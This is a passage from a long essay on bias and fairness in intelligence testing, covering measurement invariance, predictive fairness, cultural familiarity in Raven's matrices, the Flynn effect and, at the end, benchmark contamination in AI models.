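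Nobody concluded that the white students were less intelligent. Williams had shown that a tester can produce a large gap in either direction by choosing the vocabulary. But a gap created on purpose is little evidence of what causes other gaps, so his result did not show that the makers of standard tests had done the same. His test would also have been of little use to a college or an employer, because most of the Black students scored so near the top that it could hardly distinguish between them.

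### Jensen's objection

Jensen used the term "egalitarian fallacy" for the argument that a test must be biased if groups get different average scores on it. The argument assumes that the groups have the same average ability, which is one of the things people use the test to find out. A tape measure gives a higher average height for basketball players than for jockeys, but that difference doesn't make it biased.

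This logic is hard to fault, and Cattell had already made the same point about culture-fair tests. But if unequal averages do not show that a test is biased, they do not show that the groups differ in ability either, so a researcher needs other evidence to decide.

Jensen thought he had such evidence and presented it over nearly 800 pages in *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980). He argued, for example, that Black and white Americans found the same questions hard and the same ones easy, and that scores predicted success in school, work and the armed forces for both groups. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Jensen (1987) wrote that an expert panel of the National Academy of Sciences had since examined much of the same evidence and reached the same main conclusions. But his claim covered only English-speaking people born in the United States. Even if he was right, that would not show that a test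 was unbiased when given in Ethiopia or to recent immigrants.

One of the critics' two main replies came from the educational researcher Lorrie Shepard. She accepted that bias could not explain the whole difference in test scores between Black and white Americans, but denied that the evidence showed there was no bias. She seems right. When the gap is fifteen points, a test could still underestimate a group by three, which would matter to a child near a cut-off.

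A critical review of Jensen's book in The New York Review of Books argued that his statistical sense of "bias" differed from the everyday one. It pointed out that a difference in average scores does not show whether the causes are environmental, inborn, or a mix of both. Someone who calls a test biased in ordinary conversation may well mean that poverty or bad schools produced the low scores, and Jensen's statistics do not address that complaint. Anastasi had made a similar point in 1961, writing that a test can directly answer only one question about groups: "How do these groups differ under existing cultural conditions?"

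If Jensen's objection is correct, some of the evidence that persuaded psychologists to abandon culture-free tests was weaker than they thought. Pilliner's survey relied heavily on differences in average scores, including lower scores in distant societies, class differences on the Davis-Eells Games, and Ortar's gaps. We would expect these results from tests that depend on culture, but fair tests could also produce them if the groups differed in ability. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher has to compare people of the same ability from different groups.

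### Equal measurement

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the definition that most researchers now use, which he took from the Dutch psychologist Gideon Mellenbergh:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is a test score, w is the person's level of the ability the test measures, and v is the person's group. F(x | w, v) is the chance that someone with ability w in group v scores x or lower. The equation means that people with the same ability have the same chance of scoring x or lower, whichever group they belong to. It does not require the groups to have the same average ability or average score.

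The definition covers the spread of scores as well as their average. Suppose people of a given ability average 50 in both groups, but their scores vary more from day to day in one group. If the pass mark is 60, more of the people in that group will pass by luck. Meredith counted this as unfair, because equally qualified people would have different chances of getting a job or a college place.

In practice researchers usually use a simpler model, much like Spearman's equation with an intercept added:

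score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The *loading*, Spearman's *a*, is how much the score rises for each extra unit of ability. The *intercept* is the score that the model predicts for someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. Suppose the loading is 2 in both groups, but the intercept is 10 in one group and 7 in the other, perhaps because the instructions use words that the second group knows less well. Two people with an ability of 5 will then score, leaving chance aside,

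10 + 2 × 5 = 20 and 7 + 2 × 5 = 17.

The second person loses three points for belonging to the second group, and would need an ability of 6.5 to score 20. Since the loadings are the same, the loss is three points at every level of ability. If the loadings differed, the loss would grow or shrink as ability rose. (The same equation could describe people and AI models, though there is no reason to assume that they share an intercept. On a questionnaire, a habit of agreeing with everything could raise the intercept in the same way.)

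Researchers cannot observe ability directly, so they look for a difference in intercepts by comparing the gaps between groups on several subtests that are supposed to measure the same ability. Suppose three subtests have loadings of 1, 2 and 3, and one group is 3 units lower in ability on average. The gaps on the subtests should then be 3, 6 and 9 points. If the gaps are 3, 6 and 14, a difference in ability cannot account for all three, and the lower group is probably losing an extra 5 points on the third subtest for some other reason.

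Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, used this method on the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children. Earlier researchers had found that its loadings were the same for immigrant and Dutch-majority children and that few of its questions looked biased, and they had judged it highly, though not perfectly, valid for immigrants. They had not compared the intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan compared them for 196 seven-year-olds from the Dutch majority and 131 of Turkish or Moroccan descent.

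On three of the twelve subtests, the gap was too large for a difference in ability to explain. One was a vocabulary test, on which the groups differed by more than two standard deviations even though it had a lower loading than the two subtests grouped with it. Another required children to learn names from Dutch fairy tales, and the third required them to tell a story. If the other nine subtests were fair, these three lowered the immigrant children's IQ scores by about 7 points. The Dutch education ministry used cut-offs such as 85 in choosing children for special education, so an immigrant child who should have scored 90 could have scored about 83 and fallen below the cut-off.

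The example also shows why checking questions one at a time may not be enough. Test makers often look for *differential item functioning*, in which equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. Since they cannot observe ability, they usually compare people with the same score on the rest of the test. But if every name in a subtest comes from a Dutch fairy tale, children with equal scores on that subtest may find each name about equally hard, so no single question will stand out. Cuppello and colleagues report that good studies with large samples typically find some biased questions but little effect on average differences between groups, which is more reassuring about individual questions than about whole tests.

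Comparing subtests can miss bias in a similar way. Suppose two groups are equally able, but unfamiliarity with testing lowers one group's scores by 3, 6 and 9 points on the three subtests. A real difference in ability would produce the same gaps, so the statistics will show nothing wrong. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a commentary on methods for analysing questionnaires, argues for this reason that passing an invariance check does not guarantee validity. It also argues that a valid questionnaire can fail the check, because groups may legitimately respond to some questions in different ways. Jensen's evidence that Black and white Americans found the same questions hard has the same limitation, since a disadvantage that made every question somewhat harder for one group would leave the order of difficulty unchanged.

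Whether a difference in intercepts counts as bias also depends on what the tester wants to measure. Wicherts and Dolan point out that if the aim were only to measure Dutch vocabulary, the low scores on the vocabulary subtest might be accurate. But the subtest was biased as a measure of general ability. Williams's test may likewise have been a decent measure of how well students knew Black American vocabulary, and would have been unfair to the white students only if somebody had used it to measure their intelligence.

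### What checks of equal measurement have found

Raven's matrices work poorly for comparing distant cultures. Gonthier summarises a detailed review by Wicherts and colleagues of studies that used the matrices in African samples. Scores in these samples depended less on *g* and agreed less well with other tests than scores in Western samples did. Wicherts and colleagues also found signs that the test measured more than one thing, and little support for the claim that it measures ability in the same way across cultures. These findings are much better evidence against treating the matrices as culture-free than the low African averages, because they concern how the test works and not only who does well on it.

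The results are more mixed for groups living in the same country. Cuppello and colleagues found thirteen studies of adults on whether score differences reflected ability or unequal measurement, and concluded that the studies conflicted too much to settle the question. Part of the conflict comes from the methods. Several researchers, following Jensen, checked whether the gap between groups was larger on tests that depended more on *g*, and took a high correlation as evidence that the gap reflected real ability. This method resembles the comparison of subtests described above but is much less strict. Wicherts tried it in 2017 on a mixture of ability and personality questions and found the same apparent support, although nobody thinks that a personality questionnaire measures *g*. Conor Dolan and colleagues reanalysed data that earlier researchers had used in this way and could not establish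 equal measurement.

Some tests can measure two groups equally well. According to PsyPost's *Researchers validate Bildiren non verbal cognitive ability test across diverse demographic groups*, a recent non-verbal test for children gave comparable scores regardless of gender, age, school grade and ethnicity. Cuppello and colleagues also cite a study that found that an intelligence test measured men and women equally well.

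But a pass applies only to the groups that the researchers compared. Meredith noted that a test could measure men and women equally and still fail once each sex was divided by age. He also gave an example of a test failing between similar groups. His data came from 157 bright, well-educated people of about 53 in a long-running Californian study, and he could fit the men's and women's scores well only by allowing for differences that ability did not explain. On a test of general knowledge, the men scored higher than their ability predicted, almost certainly, Meredith thought, because they had more education.

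Researchers had tried the NIH Toolbox, a computerised set of cognitive tests, extensively on Americans of different ethnicities. But there was still little evidence about how it worked outside the United States when *Assessment of cross-cultural measurement invariance of the NIH toolbox fluid cognition measures* (2022) compared Jamaicans with African-Americans. A systematic review, *The cross-cultural generalizability of cognitive ability measures* (2023), describes comparisons of this kind as the strongest test of whether a construct carries over from one population to another, and recommends making them before interpreting scores across cultures.

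Researchers have often claimed measurement invariance without checking that the intercepts were equal. Wicherts looked at 110 studies of measurement invariance that psychology journals published in 2005 and found that only 27 had tested this. In 69 of the studies, the researchers said they had established invariance, but only 16 of those had ruled out a difference in intercepts. In the other 53, each person in one group could have been losing three points, as in the worked example, without anyone noticing.

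### Equal prediction

A college admissions office may care less about what a test measures than about whether it picks students who will do well. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the company that produces the SAT, the American college admissions test, proposed a standard for this purpose in the 1960s. She fitted a straight line that predicted students' college grades from their test scores:

predicted grade = a + b × score

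By her standard, a test is biased against a group if the group's members consistently get better grades than the line predicts, and biased in their favour if they consistently get worse ones.

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, describe how Cleary checked the SAT for bias among Black and white students at three state-supported colleges. She found little evidence of it. Later and larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get. By Cleary's standard, the test was biased in their favour, which surprised people who had expected the reverse.

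The evidence from employment is less consistent. Cuppello and colleagues report that several studies found the same overprediction for women and ethnic minorities, while others found that tests slightly underpredicted how well Black recruits would do in training. In some studies, predictions were less accurate for Black applicants but not consistently too high or too low. Cuppello and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether the tests predict job performance equally well for different groups.

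The outcome used to check a test for bias may itself be biased. If lecturers mark one group too harshly, an accurate test will appear to overpredict that group's grades. Employers often use managers' ratings as the measure of success, and one study found that supervisors gave higher ratings to staff of their own ethnicity. The result also depends on which outcome the researcher measures, and when. The same test might be unbiased for predicting first-year grades but biased for predicting final grades.

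Anastasi complained that culture-free tests predicted success at school and work poorly, which is a fault even in a test that predicts equally well for every group. A test with equal averages can also easily be biased by Cleary's standard. Suppose two groups average 3.0 and 2.7 in their college grades but get the same average score on the college's test. Anyone predicting grades from this test will put the second group's about 0.3 too high relative to the first group's. Tossing a coin for each student would have the same effect. If Davis and Eells had succeeded in giving rich and poor children equal averages, and the rich children had still done better at school, their test would have overpredicted the poor children's performance relative to the rich children's.

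### Why equal measurement and equal prediction conflict

When groups differ in average ability, a test can hardly ever both measure everyone equally and predict equally for everyone, though it seems reasonable to want both. This is because scores depend partly on chance. Suppose a test measures two groups in exactly the same way, and average ability is 100 in one group and 85 in the other. The test has a reliability of 0.8 within each group, which means that 80% of the variation in scores comes from ability and 20% from chance.

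What is the best estimate of someone's ability if they score 100? Truman Kelley, an American statistician, gave the formula in 1927:

estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

This gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 100 for a member of the first group and 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 85 = 97 for a member of the second.

The estimates differ even though the test treats the two groups identically. In both groups, people whose ability is 100 score 100 on average. But people who score 100 have an average ability of 100 in the first group and 97 in the second. This is because a score of 100 is well above the second group's average, and people with unusually high scores are more likely than others to have had a lucky day.

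Now suppose that college results depend only on ability. Students from the second group who scored 100 will do as well, on average, as students with an ability of 97. A college that predicts their results from those of first-group students with the same score will therefore expect too much of them, and by Cleary's standard the test is biased in their favour.

The college could make the predictions equal by subtracting 3.75 points from the score of everyone in the second group. A member of that group with a reduced score of 100 would originally have scored 103.75, and Kelley's formula then gives 0.8 × 103.75 + 0.2 × 85 = 100. The test would now meet Cleary's standard, but only because people of equal ability would get different scores. A tester could get the same effect less openly by adding questions that were unfairly hard for the second group.

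Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, credit the general result to the testing theorist Roger Millsap. He proved in 1997 for the standard model that, apart from some unusual cases, a test that meets one standard must fail the other when groups differ in the ability it measures. Borsboom and colleagues would give up equal prediction, largely because a test can meet it by being unfair to the lower-scoring group. This seems right if "bias" is meant to describe the test itself, though an admissions office might still reasonably want to know that its forecasts are off by three points.

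The result also changes what the SAT findings mean. Researchers have sometimes taken overprediction as evidence that tests favour minorities. Borsboom and colleagues point out that it could arise by chance, in the way just described, without the test favouring anyone. But that explanation requires a real difference in ability between the groups at the time of the test. They accept that there may be no such difference and that overprediction may have other causes.

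A more reliable test would reduce the conflict. With a reliability of 0.95, the estimates for a score of 100 would be 100 and 99.25. But published reliability figures usually describe the whole population. Students tend to apply to colleges that suit their scores, so the applicants to any one college are more alike in ability than students in general, and chance accounts for a larger share of the differences in their scores.

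A test that measures two groups in the same way can also make more mistakes about one of them. Borsboom and colleagues give an example in which everyone is able enough to deserve a place, some only barely. The test wrongly rejects 16% of the people who are barely able enough and 2% of the stronger ones, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other are barely able enough, the test wrongly rejects about 13% of the first group and 5% of the second. Nobody loses points because of their group, but members of the first group are more than twice as likely to be wrongly rejected.

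In simulations with a gap of one standard deviation, Borsboom and colleagues found that the share of suitable people whom the test accepted differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points. With less reliable tests, the share of accepted people who were suitable differed by as much as 20 points. In *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, Heesen and Romeijn (2022) corrected some errors in the mathematics and showed that the main result holds under much more general assumptions.

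The statistician Howard Wainer suggested, in a comment quoted by Borsboom and colleagues, that the right response depends on what the test is for. If a doctor or teacher uses a test to decide how to help someone, the aim is accuracy, and it may be right to take the group average into account. If people are competing for a place, two candidates with the same score should have the same chance, and it would be wrong to mark one down because of how others in their group did. By this reasoning, Binet's commission could have used 97 as its estimate for the second child, but a college choosing students should treat both children as having scored 100.

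### The same conflict in machine learning

Computer scientists met these problems again when companies and courts began to use machine learning, in which programs learn from past cases, to make predictions about people. Hutchinson and Mitchell compare a test question to a piece of information that the program uses, such as an applicant's income, and the test score to the program's output. Much of the mathematics of testing therefore applies directly to machine learning.

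The first round of research followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed racial discrimination by most American employers and by colleges that took federal money. Between 1966 and 1976 psychologists proposed several standards for fair selection. Robert Thorndike thought that colleges and employers should select people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. If 40% of one group and 20% of another would succeed, a college that accepted 20% of the first group should accept 10% of the second. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed instead that, among people who would succeed, a college should accept the same share from every group. Richard Darlington had shown in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's standards conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups do equally well.

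In 2016 computer scientists reintroduced Cole's standard under the name "equality of opportunity". The following year two papers proved another conflict between standards, apparently without knowing of the psychologists' work. Suppose a program accepts 80% of the people who would repay a loan and 20% of those who would not, whatever group they belong to. If 50 people in a group of 100 would repay, it accepts 40 of them and 10 of the others, so 80% of the accepted people repay. If only 20 in a group of 100 would repay, it accepts 16 of them and 16 of the others, so only half of the accepted people repay. The program makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, but the people it accepts from the second are much less likely to repay. Heesen and Romeijn note that Borsboom and colleagues had already published a similar and in some ways stronger result in 2008.

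In 2019, Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no machine learning method that corresponded to the older practice of checking individual test questions for differential item functioning. They thought a similar method could help explain why a program treated groups differently, which a single figure for fairness does not.

The psychologists never agreed on a standard. Research on mathematical definitions of fair testing largely stopped after 1976, and Cole wrote in 2001 that three decades of work had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair. Darlington had identified part of the reason in 1971, when he said he thought people had to decide, as a matter of policy, how much accuracy to give up for other aims, such as admitting more students from a disadvantaged group. The American government made such a decision in 1981, when the federal employment service began ranking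 job applicants only against members of their own ethnic group. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

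## Familiarity in puzzles made only of shapes

Wicherts and colleagues found that Raven's matrices measure ability less well in African samples than in Western ones. The reason is not obvious, because the puzzles consist of dots, lines and simple figures, and test-takers don't have to recognise objects such as chimneys or five-franc pieces. If culture affects the scores, it probably does so through habits of looking at diagrams and thinking about them, which most educated people acquired too early to remember.

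### One puzzle in seven steps

Gonthier looked for these habits by dividing the work of solving a matrix puzzle into seven steps. The steps come mostly from a 1990 study in which Patricia Carpenter and colleagues tracked people's eye movements, listened to them think aloud, and simulated the process on a computer. A fairly easy puzzle might look like this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
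| Top row | circle, one dot above | square, two dots above | triangle, three dots above |
| Middle row | square, one dot inside | triangle, two dots inside | circle, three dots inside |
| Bottom row | triangle, one dot below | circle, two dots below | ? |

The missing figure is a square with three dots below it. Each row has one circle, one square and one triangle, the number of dots increases from left to right, and the dots stay in the same position within each row.

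The first step is to explore the grid. Experienced test-takers start at the top left, compare neighbouring cells along the row and then move down, much as they would read a comic in English. Readers of Arabic and Hebrew tend to scan pictures from right to left. In this puzzle they would see the dots decrease, and in the bottom row they would reach the gap first. Some researchers have seen right-to-left readers struggle with such puzzles or fail them completely, and testers in Arabic-speaking countries have sometimes used mirror images of the originals. Someone who has rarely seen a table may not realise that the nine drawings form rows and columns.

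Next, the test-taker breaks each cell into parts. The top left cell contains a dot and a circle, but a person could easily see them as a single figure, just as readers of English see the letter i as one thing despite its separate dot. Carpenter's volunteers separated the parts by naming them. Naming shapes is harder in some languages. Kpelle speakers used their nearest word to "circle" for pots, frogs and turtles, and speakers of Himba, in Namibia, had no words for circles, squares or triangles when researchers studied them.

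In the third step the test-taker notes the features of each part, such as its shape, number and position, and holds them in memory. Even position depends partly on language. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, in Australia, do not describe one object as left or right of another. They use compass directions instead, so their description of a puzzle changes if the tester turns the paper round. (They are also very good at pointing to places hundreds of kilometres away from inside a windowless room, which no matrix test gives them credit for.)

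The fourth step is to match the parts of neighbouring cells. For example, the dots in one cell correspond to the dots in the next, although their number has changed. People usually match parts that have the same name. The Temne of Sierra Leone used one word for squares, rectangles and cubes, so a Temne speaker might match two figures that the puzzle's designer meant to be treated as different.

The test-taker then compares the matched parts and decides what has changed. This involves knowing which differences count. Everyone ignores small flaws in the printing, but speakers of some Mayan and Tamil languages also treat mirror images as the same. English readers may treat them as different because, as children, they had to learn that b and d are different letters.

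The sixth step is finding the rule. A test-taker sees growth in a row with one, two and three dots only if they count the dots and read the row of pictures as a sequence. They also have to check the rule against the second row before applying it to the third.

Finally, the test-taker combines the rules and responds. Someone who forgets about position may choose a square with three dots above it. Nearly right answers like this are the most common kind of error. Other wrong answers may reflect a preference for certain patterns. Some Aboriginal Australians tended to choose the option that repeated the cell above the gap, which in this puzzle would be a circle with three dots inside.

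Gonthier makes a good case that solving a wordless puzzle takes a lot of prior learning. But most of the evidence concerns looking, naming and remembering in general, not scores on the matrices, and Gonthier says nobody knows how much each difference matters. Some may matter little, since the Munduruku did well with geometric pictures despite having few words for geometry. There is a little direct evidence that language plays a part. When a researcher filmed children in Central Africa working on Raven's matrices, many talked to themselves under their breath, mostly in a mixture of English and their own language.

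### Wire, pencils and blocks

A better way to measure the effect of familiarity is to keep the task the same and change the materials. Robert Serpell did this with children in Zambia and England, who copied patterns by bending wire and by drawing. Many Zambian children make models out of wire. Those in the study did much better with wire than with a pencil, and better with wire than the English children, who had little experience working with it. The English children did better with pencil and paper.

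If the Zambian children had been worse at seeing or copying patterns in general, they should have done worse with both materials. Anyone who had tested them only with a pencil would have drawn the wrong conclusion. But the experiment tested copying, and a matrix puzzle also requires finding a rule.

Similar doubts apply to tests that ask people to copy designs with coloured blocks. In *Reproduction of Orientation of Kohs-Type Figures* (Deregowski, 1972), Zambian adults and children often rotated the design. They tended to make it more stable, so that a design standing on its corner would end up flat on one side. Icelandic children made too few mistakes to analyse. The consistent error suggests that the Zambians, like the Waodani, had their own idea of a good copy.

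Gustav Jahoda gave teenagers in Ghana several non-verbal tests, and the results depended heavily on the test. In the block test, most began by clinging to a single block, and they often built towers. They solved mazes very slowly. But on Raven's matrices, according to Gonthier, they came fairly close to an English sample after a lot of preparation. This suggests that preparation helped, but we would need scores from similar teenagers without it to know how much. In Uganda, contrary to what the makers of non-verbal tests expected, student nurses and technical students handled verbal tests much as English students did but had great trouble with the blocks.

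Familiarity can also raise scores above the Western average. In one study, Māori men scored almost one standard deviation (15 points on most IQ tests) higher than Western men on a block test. Gonthier thinks this may be because they knew *tukutuku*, decorative panels with similar patterns. That is plausible, but nobody assigned the men to grow up with or without the panels, so it is weaker evidence than Serpell's experiment.

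### Swimming pools and three-legged pots

*Rugby versus Soccer in South Africa* (Malda, van de Vijver and Temane, 2010) reports the most thorough of these experiments. It tested two explanations for why gaps between cultures tend to be small on simple tests of attention and memory and larger on tests of reasoning. Jensen argued that reasoning tests depend more on general ability and that the groups differ in it. Malda and colleagues suspected that reasoning tests also contain more cultural content. They wrote two versions of each test that required the same kind of thinking about different things.

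They spent three months visiting homes and schools to find out what white Afrikaans-speaking children and Black Tswana children knew well. In the test closest to Raven's matrices, children looked at a drawing with one to three pieces missing and chose the pieces that completed it. One version had scenes such as a swimming pool, and the other had scenes such as two women cooking porridge in a three-legged pot. The 501 children were about nine years old, and each took only one version, in their own language. They also took part of Raven's matrices. The average scores were:

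| | Afrikaans scenes | Tswana scenes | Raven's matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans children | 26.5 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| Urban Tswana children | 18.3 | 17.7 | 13.9 |
| Rural Tswana children | 14.8 | 18.7 | 12.8 |

The gap between the Afrikaans and rural Tswana children was almost 12 points on the Afrikaans scenes and less than 1.5 on the Tswana scenes. The Afrikaans children did worse on the Tswana scenes, so the gap did not narrow because that version was easier. The urban Tswana children, who knew something of both ways of life, did about equally well on the two versions.

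The Afrikaans children were much wealthier, so Malda and colleagues adjusted the scores for sex, school grade and signs of wealth, such as cars and televisions. After the adjustment, the Afrikaans children were 1.96 standard deviations ahead on their own version and 0.18 behind on the other. The adjustment is a little risky because the groups differed so much in wealth that few children could be fairly compared, but the unadjusted scores show the same pattern.

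Malda and colleagues expected the rural Tswana children to do clearly better than the Afrikaans children on the Tswana version, but their lead was small and could have been due to chance. They also expected familiar content to make little difference to short-term memory and a large difference to verbal reasoning, but found something closer to the opposite. Familiarity explains the results for drawings well, but not everything about the other tests.

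It is also unclear what the results mean for Raven's matrices. The rural children who nearly matched the Afrikaans children on Tswana scenes still scored 11 points lower than them on Raven's. Someone who trusts the matrices could say that the scenes mainly tested knowledge of porridge and swimming pools, while the abstract shapes measured ability more accurately. A critic could reply that the Tswana scenes showed what these children could do when they understood the drawing, and that they scored lower on Raven's because abstract shapes were unfamiliar.

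The data can't show how much of the gap on Raven's comes from unfamiliarity. Within the Afrikaans and rural groups, children's scores on the scenes and on Raven's correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so the two tests measured partly different things. Malda and colleagues also could not establish equal measurement across the three groups. The experiment does show that familiar content can create or remove a very large gap on a non-verbal test.

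### Practice

If unfamiliarity lowers scores on Raven's matrices, practice should raise them. Armstrong and Woodley (2013) describe the matrices as particularly sensitive to retesting, meaning that people tend to improve when they take them again. That is awkward for a test of the ability to solve new problems, because the puzzles are less new the second time.

But improvement alone doesn't show that the first comparison between groups was unfair. Suppose an experienced group averages 30 points on its first attempt and an inexperienced group averages 20. If practice raises the averages to 32 and 28, unfamiliarity probably accounted for at least 6 points of the original gap. If both groups gain 4 points, we learn that practice helps but not why the groups differed. The best experiment would give practice to a random half of each group and see whether the inexperienced group gained more from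 it.

Even then, people might disagree about which score to believe. Gonthier supports retesting people after they have become familiar with the format, but warns that this may inflate scores. Someone who has learned that dots in a row usually increase may do well on the next twenty puzzles without having become any better at finding new rules. But someone who understands the format for the first time may be showing an ability they already had. A higher score could mean either, so it would help to test the practised people on puzzles with rules they hadn't practised.

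### Rising scores

During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests in developed countries rose by about three IQ points a decade. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, documented the rise in the 1980s, and psychologists now call it the *Flynn effect*. The gains were largest on tests that psychologists had once regarded as culture-free, including Raven's matrices and one of Cattell's non-verbal tests.

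Comparing two generations of the same country is close to a natural experiment on culture, because they have much the same genes and usually the same language but grow up in different conditions. Genetic change is also a poor explanation because a study of 69,000 pairs of Norwegian brothers found the same rise in scores within families, where both brothers have the same parents. Scores on Cattell's test rose more than scores on tests of school knowledge, but they should have risen less if he had been right that culture did not affect them.

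A natural experiment is harder to interpret than a controlled one, because food, health, family size and schooling all changed at about the same time. Better nutrition may have contributed to the rise in test scores, but food supplements have had fairly small effects on scores, and the rise does not match very well when and where diets improved.

In the widely used Wechsler tests, scores rose least on arithmetic, vocabulary and general knowledge. They rose much more on Similarities, in which the examiner asks what two things, such as dusk and dawn, have in common. The average American child came to do better on it than 94% of their grandparents' generation had. Similarities uses words, so the gains cannot come only from people getting used to looking at shapes. If people had only been learning more at school, arithmetic and vocabulary scores should have risen most.

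Armstrong and Woodley suggest that the rise resembles what happens when people take a test twice. They classified fourteen tests by how much they depend on rules, and found that scores tended to rise more on the more rule-dependent tests, with a correlation of about 0.6. This fits their explanation, but with only fourteen tests, the true correlation could be much weaker or stronger.

### A learned way of seeing the problem

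Fox and Mitchum (2013) offer a more detailed explanation in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*. They think people learned to look for relationships that are not visible in the parts of a problem. In one of their examples, with letters in place of their symbols, the test-taker has to complete “RKM is to MRK as TRT is to KK_.” The answer is R, because every letter then appears exactly twice in each half of the problem. Nothing about the letter R suggests that it belongs to a pair, so the test-taker has to stop thinking of it as a particular letter and treat it as one of two matching things.

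Fox and Mitchum sorted the rules in Raven's matrices into three levels by how much the matching parts have in common. In the puzzle with circles and squares, the rule about the number of dots is at the lowest level, because the dots look alike and each number always appears in the same column. The rule that every row contains one of each shape is at the middle level, because a circle still looks like a circle but moves from column to column. At the highest level, matching parts differ in both appearance and position and share only a role, such as being one of a pair.

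This explanation fits an earlier experiment that Fox and Mitchum describe. Researchers replaced the figures in Raven's puzzles with ordinary letters or invented letter-like symbols, but kept the logic the same. People found the letters easiest, the invented symbols harder, and Raven's own figures hardest. Part of the difficulty of Raven's puzzles is therefore seeing which parts correspond, which people must do before they can reason about the rule.

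To test the idea across generations, Fox and Mitchum compared 2,256 young British adults, who had taken an advanced version of the matrices in about 1961, with 1,611 students from five recent studies in several countries. The British group had done unusually well for its time, and the two groups had similar average pass rates, 60% and 63%, but they did well on different puzzles. The recent students had gained most on puzzles with higher-level rules, with a correlation of 0.60 between a puzzle's level and the gain. The number of rules made little difference to the gain once Fox and Mitchum had allowed for level.

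The groups were not ideal for comparison because the earlier one was mostly men, many of them air force recruits, and the later one was mostly women at university. But neither difference obviously explains why the gains follow the level of the rules so closely, and each of the five recent samples showed the same pattern on its own.

Fox and Mitchum then tested 72 people with an average age of 73 and 151 with an average age of 19. They counted how many rules each answer obeyed, even when it was wrong. A square with three dots above it, for example, would obey two of the three rules in the earlier puzzle. Among people with the same number of right answers, the older ones had found slightly more rules. We would expect this if they could keep track of several rules but were more likely to lose the point because of one very abstract rule. But Fox and Mitchum did not find the more direct evidence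 they were looking for, that older people coped less well with abstract rules than younger people with the same score. They blamed the answer options in Raven's test, which rarely allow a researcher to detect such a difference.

The age difference was an obvious weakness, so *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (Fox and Mitchum, 2014) compared people of the same age from two generations only 20 years apart. They had taken tests in which they continued a series of letters, months or days. In the series *aybycydy*, the repeated y makes it easy to see that the next letter is e. The answer to *abbacddceff* is also e, but the test-taker has to notice that each group of four has the pattern first, second, second, first. As predicted, the later generation did better on the more abstract items than people of equal overall ability from the earlier generation.

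These results mean that the matrices fail the standard of equal measurement across generations. Other researchers had found the same for whole sets of intelligence tests. When measurement is unequal, a rise in average scores cannot come only from people having more of the ability that the test always measured. A young man in 1961 and a student in 2005 could both solve 22 of the 36 puzzles and have different strengths. Unequal measurement between distant cultures is also less surprising if it can appear within one country in 20 years. But these results do not show that the same habit of thought explains the gaps between cultures.

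The gains may reflect more than familiarity with the test, because a habit of looking for hidden relationships may also be useful in a laboratory, an office or an argument. The Flynn effect is therefore stronger evidence that culture affects scores than that the scores are misleading. It is also a problem for Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence, because something people have learned seems to improve their ability to solve new problems.

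### What similar orders of difficulty can show

People who think the matrices are fair can point out that different groups tend to find the same puzzles hard. The puzzles' pass rates correlated above 0.90 between any two of Fox and Mitchum's five recent samples, one of which was made up of African and non-African engineering students in South Africa. If some of these students had lacked a particular piece of knowledge, such as how to read a rotated figure, they should have found the puzzles that required it unusually hard.

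This is good evidence against unfamiliarity that affects some puzzles more than others, at least among university students, who have all had years of schooling. But, like Jensen's evidence about Black and white Americans, it cannot rule out a disadvantage that makes every puzzle harder for one group. Suppose four puzzles have pass rates of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% in one group, and 80%, 55%, 30% and 15% in another. The correlation between the two groups' pass rates is 0.99, although the second group does much worse.

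A similar order also doesn't show that people solve the puzzles in the same way. When Fox and Mitchum scored answers only as right or wrong, a model with a single ability fitted both the older and younger generations well, and only 5 of the 32 puzzles appeared to work differently between them. When they also counted the rules people had found, 18 puzzles appeared to work differently. A researcher who looked only at right and wrong answers would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

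Gaps that remain after practice are also hard to interpret. They are evidence that a few confusing instructions did not cause the whole difference. But a child who has played with blocks and puzzles since the age of two has had far more practice than any tester can provide in an afternoon, so the remaining gap could reflect either ability or that earlier experience.

Gonthier suggests studying each step of solving a puzzle separately instead of comparing total scores. Researchers could track people's eyes as they look over a grid, have them name the parts of a figure, and test their memory for shapes. If low scorers did these tasks as well as high scorers but still missed the rule, unfamiliarity with diagrams would be a poor explanation of their scores. If they went wrong at an earlier step, their scores would be weak evidence of how well they can find rules.

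## Familiarity in tests of machine reasoning

An AI model may have had far more practice with puzzles than a child who takes Raven's matrices, because its developers can train it on millions of them. But other researchers can change the puzzles and test the same model again, so the effect of practice should be easier to measure in a machine than in a child.

A test-taker can be familiar with a test in at least four ways. With Raven's matrices, they would be:

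- *Exact items.* The test-taker has seen the same puzzle before, perhaps with its answer.
- *Close variants.* They have seen the puzzle with stars in place of the circles.
- *Format.* They know that the drawings form rows and columns and that one of the options fills the gap.
- *Type of task.* They have practised finding hidden rules in sets of pictures.

If a model has seen the exact answer, its score is almost no evidence of reasoning. Practice with a type of task is harder to judge, because people also get good at things by practising them.

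### Questions that nobody had seen

Contamination is common because companies collect training text from the internet, where most benchmarks end up. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a review of the evidence, cites a study in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had learned five out of seven public datasets well enough to produce accurate samples of them.

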